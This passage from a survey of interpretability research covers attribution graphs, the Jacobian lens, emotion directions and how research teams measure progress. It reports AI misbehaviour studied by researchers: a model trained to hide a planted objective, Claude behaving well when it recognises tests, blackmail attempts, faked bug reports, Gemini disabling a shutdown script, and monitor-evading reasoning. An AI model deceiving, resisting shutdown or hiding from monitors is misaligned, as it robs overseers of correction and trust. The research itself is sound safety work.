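The most consistent finding was that even simple prompts involve complicated mechanisms. How researchers simplify a graph therefore affects what a reader sees. In the graphs for "small" in English, French and Chinese, 27 features belonged to groups that work across languages. Twenty of them were active for all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three simplified graphs.

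Experiments on the network partly guard against wishful reading, especially because the researchers labelled and grouped features before measuring the effects of changing them. But the way they intervened guarantees some of the agreement between graph and network, so they give most weight to changes in the final output. They also had to use unnatural strengths, such as setting the synonym features to six times their normal activity to make Claude give a synonym of "small" instead of an opposite.

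No one has an independent account of how Claude writes couplets, so the graph can't be checked against one. For modular addition, researchers could test the network on every input because it was so small, and they still revised their explanation several times. The accounts of Claude have been tested far less, though researchers from five organisations have replicated and extended the attribution-graph work, as Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report.

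### From ten features to one curve

The clearest improvement on an attribution graph came from replacing its features with a simpler idea. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The network has to compute how many characters are on the current line, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word will fit, but it receives tokens rather than individual characters.

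The graph for one prompt included a feature that was active when the line had 35 to 55 characters and another for 45 to 65. The researchers found ten such features, usually with two active at a time. They then averaged the network's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a single twisting curve, with the ten features spaced along it, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation among them. A count is therefore a position on the curve, which can fall between two features. If features centred on 45 and 55 are equally active, the count is about 50.

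The curve also simplifies the next step, in which attention heads compare the count with the line width. Suppose that both lie on a circle, with count $i$ at angle $\theta i$ and width $w$ at angle $\theta w$. If a head rotates the counts by an angle $\delta$, the match between the two is

$$\cos\big(\theta(w-i)-\delta\big),$$

which is greatest when $w - i = \delta/\theta$. With $\theta$ at 2 degrees and $\delta$ at 10, the head responds most strongly when 5 characters remain, whether the line is 40 characters wide or 120. A diagram of features would need separate connections for many pairs of counts and widths. The real curve is more complicated than a circle, and Claude uses several heads with different rotations. One head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but the heads together can.

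Ablating the six dimensions greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. In a prompt with 42 characters on the last line, the researchers replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for other counts, which changed whether Claude ended the line. They also found character sequences, which they call visual illusions, that disrupt the counting. The account thus led to new predictions about ordinary text as well as about interventions.

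Adding features would not have produced this explanation. Feature sets of different sizes contained the same family, but some of its members split according to line width. Gurnee and colleagues call the burden of so many pieces a "complexity tax". The features were still a useful starting point. In an earlier attempt without the graph, the researchers had made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the network doesn't represent cleanly.

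Finding a curve takes researchers a lot of time. It is easiest when they already know which quantity, such as a character count, varies along the curve, and would be much harder for a concept that nobody knows how to measure. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* gives the result some support by describing a similar curve in a small network trained to predict line breaks. Ablating the curve had no effect early in training but did more and more damage as it formed.

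### Words a network is ready to produce

The Jacobian lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to interpret neurons, gives a much less complete description than an SAE. It comes from a study of newer Claude networks by Gurnee and colleagues. For each layer $\ell$, they averaged Jacobians, the grids of small effects described earlier, over 1,000 pieces of text:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

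Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at one token, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last layer's activation at that token or a later one. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$, rescaling the result and applying the network's output weights gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. An older method, the logit lens, omits $J_\ell$ and works less well in early layers.

Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". On 50 similar two-step questions, such swaps produced the expected answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The researchers also used the lens to detect planned rhymes in Sonnet 4.5. At the start of a couplet's second line, the lens showed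 "fight", and swapping "fight" for "light" at every token changed "the coming fight" to "the morning light". This supports the earlier finding with a different method and network.

The lens directions account for no more than 10 per cent of the variance in activations, which would be a very poor score for an SAE, but they carry much of the information that matters for these questions. The researchers divided the representation of each unspoken step into the part that a few lens directions could express, about 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and the rest. Swapping the first part gave the expected answer in 61 per cent of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 28 per cent. Reconstruction error would therefore have been a poor guide to which part better explained the answer.

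The lens misses other computations completely, and a researcher using only the lens would not have found the counting curve. When Claude continued text of a fixed width, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. Numbers did appear when Claude was asked how long the line was, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

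Gurnee and colleagues also tested a prediction of their account. If Claude reasons with concepts it is ready to put into words, then training it to express certain ideas when interrupted should change its behaviour even when nobody interrupts. They trained Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles partway through tasks, then tested it, without asking for reflection, on reports about software bugs that an AI agent had faked. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ablating 176 lens directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's score at 0.25.

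This is one of the strongest results in these case studies, because the account predicted the outcome of a new kind of training. The ablation was less decisive on a second test of deception. It raised the trained network's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but it also raised the original network's score from 0.38 to 0.48, so some of the increase was unrelated to the training.

Later refinements have focused on making readings clearer. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* changes how the lens calculates gradients, to limit the errors that build up between layers. The J++ lens, from Ayonrinde and Lindsey, combines this change with their method of grouping activations. It also gives little weight to groups that produce poor readings and filters out spurious words. It finds the intermediate steps of reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens, which makes it a better tool for forming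 hypotheses, although the improvement is not itself a new prediction about behaviour.

The J-lens may not work on every network. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that it did worse than the logit lens on one measure at all 11 layers tested. The replication calculated the J-lens from 30 and then 150 pieces of text instead of 1,000, though going from 30 to 150 made almost no difference. GPT-2 is also far smaller than Claude, and Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether small networks have the same structure.

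### Emotion concepts

Researchers can also choose the concepts first and then look for matching directions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, began with 171 words for emotions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories about each, averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. This is a form of the difference-in-means method that did well on AxBench. They also removed patterns common in neutral text.

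The resulting directions respond to more than emotional vocabulary. For instance, their activity changed as the researchers raised the painkiller dose in a prompt from safe to dangerous, keeping the other words the same.

The researchers then asked Claude to choose between pairs from a list of 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" direction tended to have high scores (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to have low ones (−0.74). To test whether the directions influence Claude's choices, the researchers strengthened them while Claude read about an activity. Strengthening "blissful" raised the activity's score by an average of 212 points. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with that lead would be chosen about 77 per cent of the time over one it had previously been level with.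 Strengthening "hostile" lowered scores by 303 points. Across 35 emotions, the original correlations predicted the effects of strengthening each direction well (r = 0.85).

Sofroniew and colleagues also report that the directions affect how often Claude cheats on tasks, attempts blackmail or flatters users. They stress that none of this implies that Claude feels anything. They made their successful predictions with a well-chosen set of concepts and didn't try to reconstruct the activations. But the directions don't explain how the network gets from a description of an activity to an emotion, and the method can't find concepts outside that set.

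Averaging can make SAEs more useful for describing text too. In *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) trained an SAE on the average activation over a whole message. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then tried to identify a message from among ten using only its SAE features. It succeeded 74 per cent of the time with the averaged features and 95 per cent with those of a standard SAE, but it preferred the averaged features as a description of the message 77 per cent of the time. In one message, an assistant wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9. The standard SAE's strongest features were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. The coarser description was more informative in this case, though the comparison didn't test whether it predicts behaviour.

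### Which features steer behaviour

Two features can respond to the same text but have different effects on a model's output. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, describe two transcoder features for green that were active when they asked Claude for the colour of grass. Both features were active on similar example texts and promoted similar words. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

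The researchers then looked at which later features each of the two features influences, giving more weight to features that are often active together. The first influenced features for naming colours, while the second influenced features for hex codes, which represent colours as numbers in software. This suggested that the second feature should matter when someone asks for the hex code for green. When the researchers suppressed it on that question, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

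To test whether this works more generally, they collected ten groups of three to five similar features, in which only one feature steered the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group, scoring 0 if it put the right one first and 1 if it put it last. Random guessing would average 0.5. With only examples of text that activated the features, Claude scored 0.457. Adding the words the features promoted improved the score slightly, to 0.446, while adding downstream connections instead improved it to 0.381. All three kinds of information together gave 0.355, equivalent to ranking the right feature between second and third in a group of five.

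A small preliminary study found a real but modest gain from tracing more connections, without adding features or reducing error. The same approach picked out one of several "desperation" features in Claude Haiku 4.5. That feature was the only one of them that made the network attempt blackmail in a test scenario when strengthened.

### A network with a planted objective

Researchers can partly make up for the lack of a known answer by training a network to have a particular flaw. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025, as Gurnee and colleagues describe in their study of the Jacobian lens. Marks's group trained a network to treat reward models, the systems that score answers during training, as having certain biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. The network learned to satisfy these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Teams then tried to discover this objective,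 some from the network's answers alone and others with access to its internal workings.

In a later study of the same network, Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder and found a feature for the concept of reward-model biases. The feature was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject, but in only one of the same 100 messages when presented outside a conversation. When they suppressed this and related features, the chance that the network would add an unwanted verse after a poem fell from about 48 to 12 per cent. In another later study, Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens and found "reward" and "bias" at the start of the network's answers to unrelated questions. They found neither word when they applied the same lens to a version without the hidden objective, or when they applied the logit lens to the version with it.

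Both groups knew the objective before they looked for it, so their results are weaker evidence than success in a blind search would be. The transcoder's training text also included the fictional documents that had taught the network about the biases, so the transcoder saw many examples of the concept. An auditor who didn't know what was hidden wouldn't know which documents to include. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method is very likely to miss important computations in a real safety audit.

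Knowing what a network was trained to do also doesn't show how it does it. When asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the network answered "Chocolate". The features for reward-model biases contributed only weakly to this answer. Features for ordinary cooking, such as herbs, contributed more, and training seemed to have connected them directly to chocolate. Finding the hidden objective alone would therefore have left most of the answer unexplained.

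## How research programmes can measure the gap

An auditor who only wants to know whether a network has a hidden objective could call the chocolate investigation a success, but someone who wants to know why the network answered "Chocolate" would call it mostly a failure. Research teams disagree similarly about what counts as progress. Since late 2025, two of the best-known teams have stopped treating a complete explanation of a network as their main goal.

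### Google DeepMind's move to measurable tasks

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from complete reverse engineering, the attempt to work out everything a network computes. The team now chooses problems it thinks matter for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) and measures progress on tasks with a clear result.

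One reason is that networks now sometimes cheat, scheme or behave differently when they detect a test, so researchers can study these problems directly. Older interpretability methods work poorly here because the behaviour involves large networks, long written reasoning and many steps of action. The team was also disappointed with progress in reverse engineering, including its own. SAE error showed no sign of going away, networks compensated when researchers ablated a part, and networks designed to be interpretable seemed unlikely to become efficient enough to compete with the best ordinary ones.

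The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them mainly by reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. The error fell, but no one could say how low it needed to be, or what researchers could do with a more accurate SAE that they couldn't do with a less accurate one. The team learned more from predictions that could fail, such as that SAE probes would cope better with new jailbreaks. It now thinks researchers should judge even full reverse engineering by results on tasks.

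Its main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. In the company's usual alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to 0 per cent, because Claude had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested from Claude's activations, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

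The experiment explained very little about how Claude recognises a test, but it showed that the original score was misleading. The 8 per cent figure is less certain because, if the direction also contained concepts related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened but says researchers need to check for it.

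### Guarding against a poor proxy

The DeepMind team uses "North Star" for a project's real goal and "proxy task" for the measurable task that stands in for it. For example, researchers can't yet test whether a method will stop future networks from behaving differently under observation, but they can test the method on a current network that does so.

A proxy can stop being useful once researchers work hard to score well on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose a lie detector responds only when a network writes that it is about to lie. It could score perfectly on a benchmark full of such statements and miss every lie the network doesn't announce. The team therefore asks, before starting, whether success on the task would convince it that it had moved closer to its goal. During the project it looks for ways to succeed at the task without getting closer to the goal, tests on different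 kinds of input, and changes the task if necessary. It also tries simple methods first, such as prompting and reading the network's written reasoning, and develops new ones only when those fail.

Exploratory projects can start without a task, but the team tries to limit them to about two weeks, after which they should produce a testable prediction. The prediction shouldn't depend entirely on interpretability's own concepts. For example, "this SAE feature represents awareness of being tested" is weaker evidence than "strengthening this direction makes the network attempt blackmail more often".

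A proxy task can also test understanding directly. In one project the team supervised, researchers compared a network before and after training in step-by-step reasoning. The two versions differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the trained version goes back over its work. The researchers suspected that the original could already do this but was bad at judging when. To test this, they let the original write the answers and used the trained version only to signal when to go back. This recovered a substantial part of the trained version's performance, as they would expect if much of what the training taught was timing.

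Blind audits of networks with hidden objectives are another such test. In the best-known one, the auditors could search the training data, which included some obviously suspicious documents, so a good text search could partly replace an understanding of the network. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later reported that AI agents using natural language autoencoders could succeed without seeing the training data, but researchers had still deliberately trained the network to misbehave.

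*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post, objects that a team pursuing both understanding and a score will end up pursuing only the score. It adds that a system that puts activations into words may invent the thoughts it is supposed to report. A false description could still contain enough clues for an agent to pass an audit. The remedy is to test the description's specific claims as well as the agent's final answer, which takes more work than most benchmarks require.

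### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), the team used to aim mainly to explain networks' mechanisms in full, by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year it has moved toward work that it expects to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

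One reason is that developers may soon learn less from a network's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude networks at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If networks write down less of their reasoning, a monitor will have to read the activations. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a network was representing when it acted and what led to the action, and they have to explain their findings to the public.

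Monitoring and investigation need different measures of the gap. A monitor works if it catches misbehaviour with few false alarms, even if no one knows how the network produces the signal it detects. An investigation of an incident has to identify a cause, so the behaviour should disappear or become rarer when investigators rerun the situation without that cause.

Lindsey's team still does basic research on how networks reason and how they generalise from their training, including work that describes them at different levels of abstraction. The studies of emotion concepts and the Jacobian lens, described earlier, for example, give higher-level descriptions.

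Some researchers at Anthropic also continue to study the obstacles to the older goal. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) examines a problem that would remain even with a perfect list of features. Features affect one another through the residual stream, which has fewer dimensions than there are features, so the features' directions overlap. Suppose one feature writes to the direction (1, 0) and a later one reads from the direction (0.3, 0.95). The calculated connection between them is 0.3, even if it serves no purpose in the network. If the two features are never active together, the connection never affects an output, but a diagram drawn from the weights would still include it.

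Many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens because they were accidental. Turner and colleagues therefore trained a one-layer transformer in which they could examine each connection, and scored connections by how strongly they affect the output and whether that effect helps or harms the network. A longer list of features wouldn't solve this problem, because it would add more accidental connections to rule out.

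The two companies' teams differ on when to use objective tasks. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Lindsey finds them useful as a final check but not especially helpful during the research. The experiment on Sonnet 4.5 began because researchers were curious what would happen if they steered Claude toward thinking it was in real use. The DeepMind team thinks this exploratory approach suits Lindsey's group partly because the group is often among the first to study a new network, when there is a lot to discover.

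### Whether complex systems have short explanations

Some critics think both teams should have changed course much earlier. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that networks are complex systems, whose behaviour comes from the combined effect of huge numbers of weakly interacting parts. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons.

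Hendrycks and Hiscott argue mainly from the difference in size between a network and its explanation. The weights of an advanced network take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If so short an explanation captured the network's behaviour, they say, developers could probably have built a much smaller network. Geoffrey Hinton made a similar point in 2018 when he said that if simple rules were enough to recognise a pedestrian, programmers would have solved the problem long ago. A shorter explanation has to leave something out, and Hendrycks and Hiscott expect it to leave out the unusual cases where no simple rule applies, which are often the dangerous ones.

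Hendrycks and Hiscott also judged the returns from more than a decade of mechanistic interpretability research to be "roughly nonexistent". They cite a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months working out how Chinchilla, a network with 70 billion parameters, performed one task. The parts the researchers identified worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay from Stanford University, replies that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because people designed and built them, and because they are closed and deterministic. It adds that the difficulty of biology hasn't discouraged biologists. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks complexity makes explanation impossible. Experimenters can repeat a network's computation exactly and change any part of it, which biologists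 can't do with an animal. But perfect access doesn't make an explanation shorter, as the microprocessor study showed, so the argument about size needs a separate answer.

An explanation of one behaviour doesn't have to compress the whole network. Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons to explain the choice between "is" and "are", but that result doesn't imply that 200 neurons could do everything else the network does. People can also use explanations that are too long to remember, just as an engineer can look up the relevant part of a manual without learning the rest.

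The argument about unusual cases is harder to answer. The DeepMind team believes that networks have some clear structure, which accounts for the main factors in their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. The team says interpretability has succeeded with the clear structure but made little progress on the rest. This matters for some of the field's largest ambitions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that looking inside networks might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically. An explanation that covers only the main factors couldn't support a claim about all jailbreaks, because attackers look for the exceptions.

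Hendrycks and Hiscott would work from the top down, starting with patterns across many neurons and using them to make networks more honest or harder to attack. They call this approach representation engineering. Other researchers now do similar work under the name of interpretability. The direction subtracted from Sonnet 4.5 and the emotion directions are patterns of this kind. Researchers still disagree about whether to put much effort into studying the smaller parts as well. Results since May 2025 don't settle the question, because many of the practical successes used a network's internal workings without explaining them in detail.

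### Whether practical payoff is the right test

Other researchers object to judging a young science by its usefulness. By that standard, Darwin's theory would have had no value until breeders used it to improve crops. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that it is almost impossible to predict how the most important discoveries will be useful, and asks readers to imagine Newton forecasting the effects of mechanics before inventing it. On this view, a plan that must produce useful results within ten years will steer people away from the deepest questions.

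The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it there should be. Their claim is about what the next researcher should work on, because the team thinks curiosity already attracts more people to basic research than its value justifies. Another commenter notes that Thomas Kuhn thought scientists accept a paradigm because it solves a few problems they consider urgent, and proxy tasks are meant to identify roughly that kind of problem.

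One weakness of the comparison with Darwin and Newton is that their theories passed demanding tests long before they had practical uses. Newton's, for example, predicted the motions of planets and tides. Usefulness may be the wrong standard for basic research, but lower reconstruction error isn't a substitute for successful prediction. Many defenders of basic research agree, and say it should make principled, falsifiable predictions. The DeepMind team counts such predictions as proxy tasks, so the two sides disagree less about how to test an explanation than about which explanations are worth seeking.

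Full reverse engineering still has defenders. Gao (2025) replied to the DeepMind team within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, arguing that understanding a network's mechanisms can make it much easier to find out what is going on, and that researchers are finding simpler and more faithful circuits, including in weight-sparse networks. Critics have asked what "full" understanding would mean. It could mean that a person can answer any question about the network, but no one has shown how to measure progress toward that. Cammarata is optimistic for a different reason. If neurons are already understandable, researchers can use AI agents to experiment very quickly on the network itself, without an SAE.

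### Scoring an explanation by surprise

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, has proposed a single score for explanations. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes ARC's aim as combining mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. ARC wants to use mathematical rather than verbal explanations to check that a network won't behave dangerously in situations no one foresaw.

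ARC supported the work on compact proofs. But *ARC formal verification*, a set of notes on the programme, reports that ARC doubts such guarantees can scale to large networks. ARC prefers heuristic explanations, which can treat quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection. In the earlier example of 100 small errors, a proof had to allow for a total error of 1. With a heuristic explanation, researchers could estimate 0.1, then revise the estimate if the errors turned out to be related.

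To compare heuristic explanations, ARC adds two amounts of surprise, both in bits:

$$S_{\text{total}} = S(E) + S(B \mid E).$$

$S(E)$ is the number of bits needed to specify the explanation $E$. $S(B \mid E)$ is how surprising the behaviour $B$ remains once someone has the explanation. If the explanation gives the behaviour a probability of $p$, this is $-\log_2 p$. A good explanation reduces the surprise of the behaviour by more bits than it takes to specify the explanation.

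An invented circuit of logic gates has eight inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 for all 256 combinations. Someone who expects each output to be a coin toss faces 256 bits of surprise. Suppose they learn that the last gate outputs 1 if either of two wires carries a 1. If they treat the wires as independent coin tosses, they expect a 1 with probability ¾, and the surprise falls to 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits. But if the circuit's wiring ensures that one wire always carries the opposite of the other, the output has to be 1. Pointing out that wiring removes the remaining surprise, so if the description takes 20 bits, the total of description and surprise is 20 bits.

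Someone could also check all 256 combinations separately. That would leave no surprise, but it would add 256 facts at one bit each, so the total would be no lower than at the start. The score therefore penalises the full trace that Ayonrinde and Jaburi described.

A method that looked only for the shortest summary of the outputs would choose "always 1". ARC's score is for explanations of a particular circuit, so an explanation must show how that circuit's gates lead to the result.

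The score still depends on what someone finds surprising beforehand, just as Gauderis and colleagues' description lengths depend on the choice of code. It is also easier to apply to logic than to facts learned from data. A network may predict "Paris" after "The capital of France is" because its training text contained that fact, and no mathematical argument from the network's structure alone would lead anyone to expect it. ARC remains committed to the general approach. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director calls the search for mechanistic explanations "an ambitious bet" and plans to use such explanations to detect and correct misaligned behaviour.

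### Rare failures and the choice of inputs

Every measure of the gap depends on the inputs. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 inputs are ordinary and one is unusual. An interpretability model is wrong about the network's behaviour on 1 per cent of the ordinary inputs and 90 per cent of the unusual ones. Its average error is

$$0.999 \times 0.01 + 0.001 \times 0.9 = 0.0109,$$

or about 1.1 per cent. A refinement then halves the error on ordinary inputs but makes the interpretability model wrong about every unusual one. The average falls to 0.6 per cent, so the refinement looks like a clear success. If people later use the network in a setting where one input in five is unusual, the error is 18.8 per cent for the old version and 20.4 per cent for the refined one.

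A single figure such as loss recovered can hide this kind of change. Researchers avoid this problem by stating which behaviour and inputs a measurement covers. "The SAE recovers 98 per cent of the loss" is less informative than "on requests written in English, this circuit correctly predicts 98 per cent of the network's refusals". The second statement also makes clear that no one has tested the circuit on requests in French. According to testingthewaters, researchers should choose inputs based on their original reason for studying networks, which was to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour.

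An explanation may also hold for one network and fail for another. The DeepMind team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The team read Gemini's written reasoning and concluded that the model was confused about which instruction came first. Gemini always complied when the prompt was changed to make clear that shutdown took priority, as the explanation predicted. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex networks occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt, so confusion over priorities may not fully explain their behaviour.

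Some failures are too rare to find by running the network. If a network does something dangerous once in a million runs, researchers need about three million runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, warns that such failures can become much more common when the inputs change. One of his examples is a network that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, so no number of tests on present-day text would trigger the change.

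Hilton thinks methods that look inside the network are more promising for this problem, and his team has tested several on transformers with one to four layers. *Heuristic explanations*, a short profile of ARC's programme, describes the current target as an explanation that predicts the properties of the network's outputs on a given set of inputs at least as accurately as sampling does. This is a useful minimum standard, because people would learn more about the outputs by running the network than from an explanation that falls short of it.

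Scoring by surprise doesn't by itself solve the problem of rare events. If an explanation gives a one-in-a-million event a chance of one in a billion, it is wrong by a factor of a thousand, but the error adds fewer than 10 bits of surprise per million runs. In a discussion of *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC suggested adjusting an explanation to focus on the rare cases that matter, and said it was considering objectives other than surprise for this purpose.

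### A worked comparison

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a shop uses a network to read customers' messages and decide whether to give a refund. Researchers build two interpretability models of this decision. The small one is a rule based on four features, such as whether the customer mentions damage. The large one has 400 features and the connections between them.

| Measure | Small | Large |
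|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the network on messages used to build it | 91% | 99% |
| Agrees on new messages of the same kind | 90% | 95% |
| Agrees on messages from a new group, business customers | 86% | 74% |
| Correctly predicts the effect of ablating a part of the network | 55% | 80% |
| Predicts the network's rare wrongful refunds | 0% | 60% |
| Description length | 300 bits | 20,000 bits |
| Cost to build | 3 days | 60 days |

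The small model is the better choice for a manager who wants to tell staff how the network usually decides, because it is right nine times in ten and staff can remember it. It is also the better choice for business customers. The large model does worse on their messages because many of its features depend on phrases that only private customers use. Researchers can easily miss this weakness if they test the model only on familiar kinds of message.

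An engineer who wants to repair the network needs the large model, because it better predicts what will happen when a part changes. The small model leaves out most of the parts the engineer might alter.

Which explanation is best for predicting large numbers of ordinary decisions depends on how many decisions there are. A simplified version of the surprise score adds an explanation's length to the surprise that remains in the decisions. If refunds and refusals are equally common, each decision has 1 bit of surprise without an explanation. An interpretability model that is right 90 per cent of the time leaves 0.47 bits per decision, and one that is right 95 per cent of the time leaves 0.29.

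| Number of decisions | No explanation | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 bits | 4,990 bits | 22,864 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 bits | 469,296 bits | 306,397 bits |

For 10,000 decisions, the large model is worse than having no explanation. It becomes better than the small one after about 108,000 decisions, when its greater accuracy outweighs its length.

An auditor might care only about wrongful refunds, which the network gives for one message in 10,000. Predicting all of them instead of none would raise an interpretability model's overall agreement by only 0.01 percentage points, so the auditor has to measure agreement on them separately. If the researchers have 20 examples and the large model predicts 12, its true rate of predicting them could plausibly be from 39 to 78 per cent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting this kind of uncertainty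 and testing rival explanations.

The auditor should also try a simpler method, such as a classifier trained on past wrongful refunds. If it catches 16 of the 20, it is better at detecting them, but the large model may still be better for explaining why they happen. Shone and Dunlap got similarly mixed results with the neurons they tested, which matched trained methods at steering but usually not at detection.
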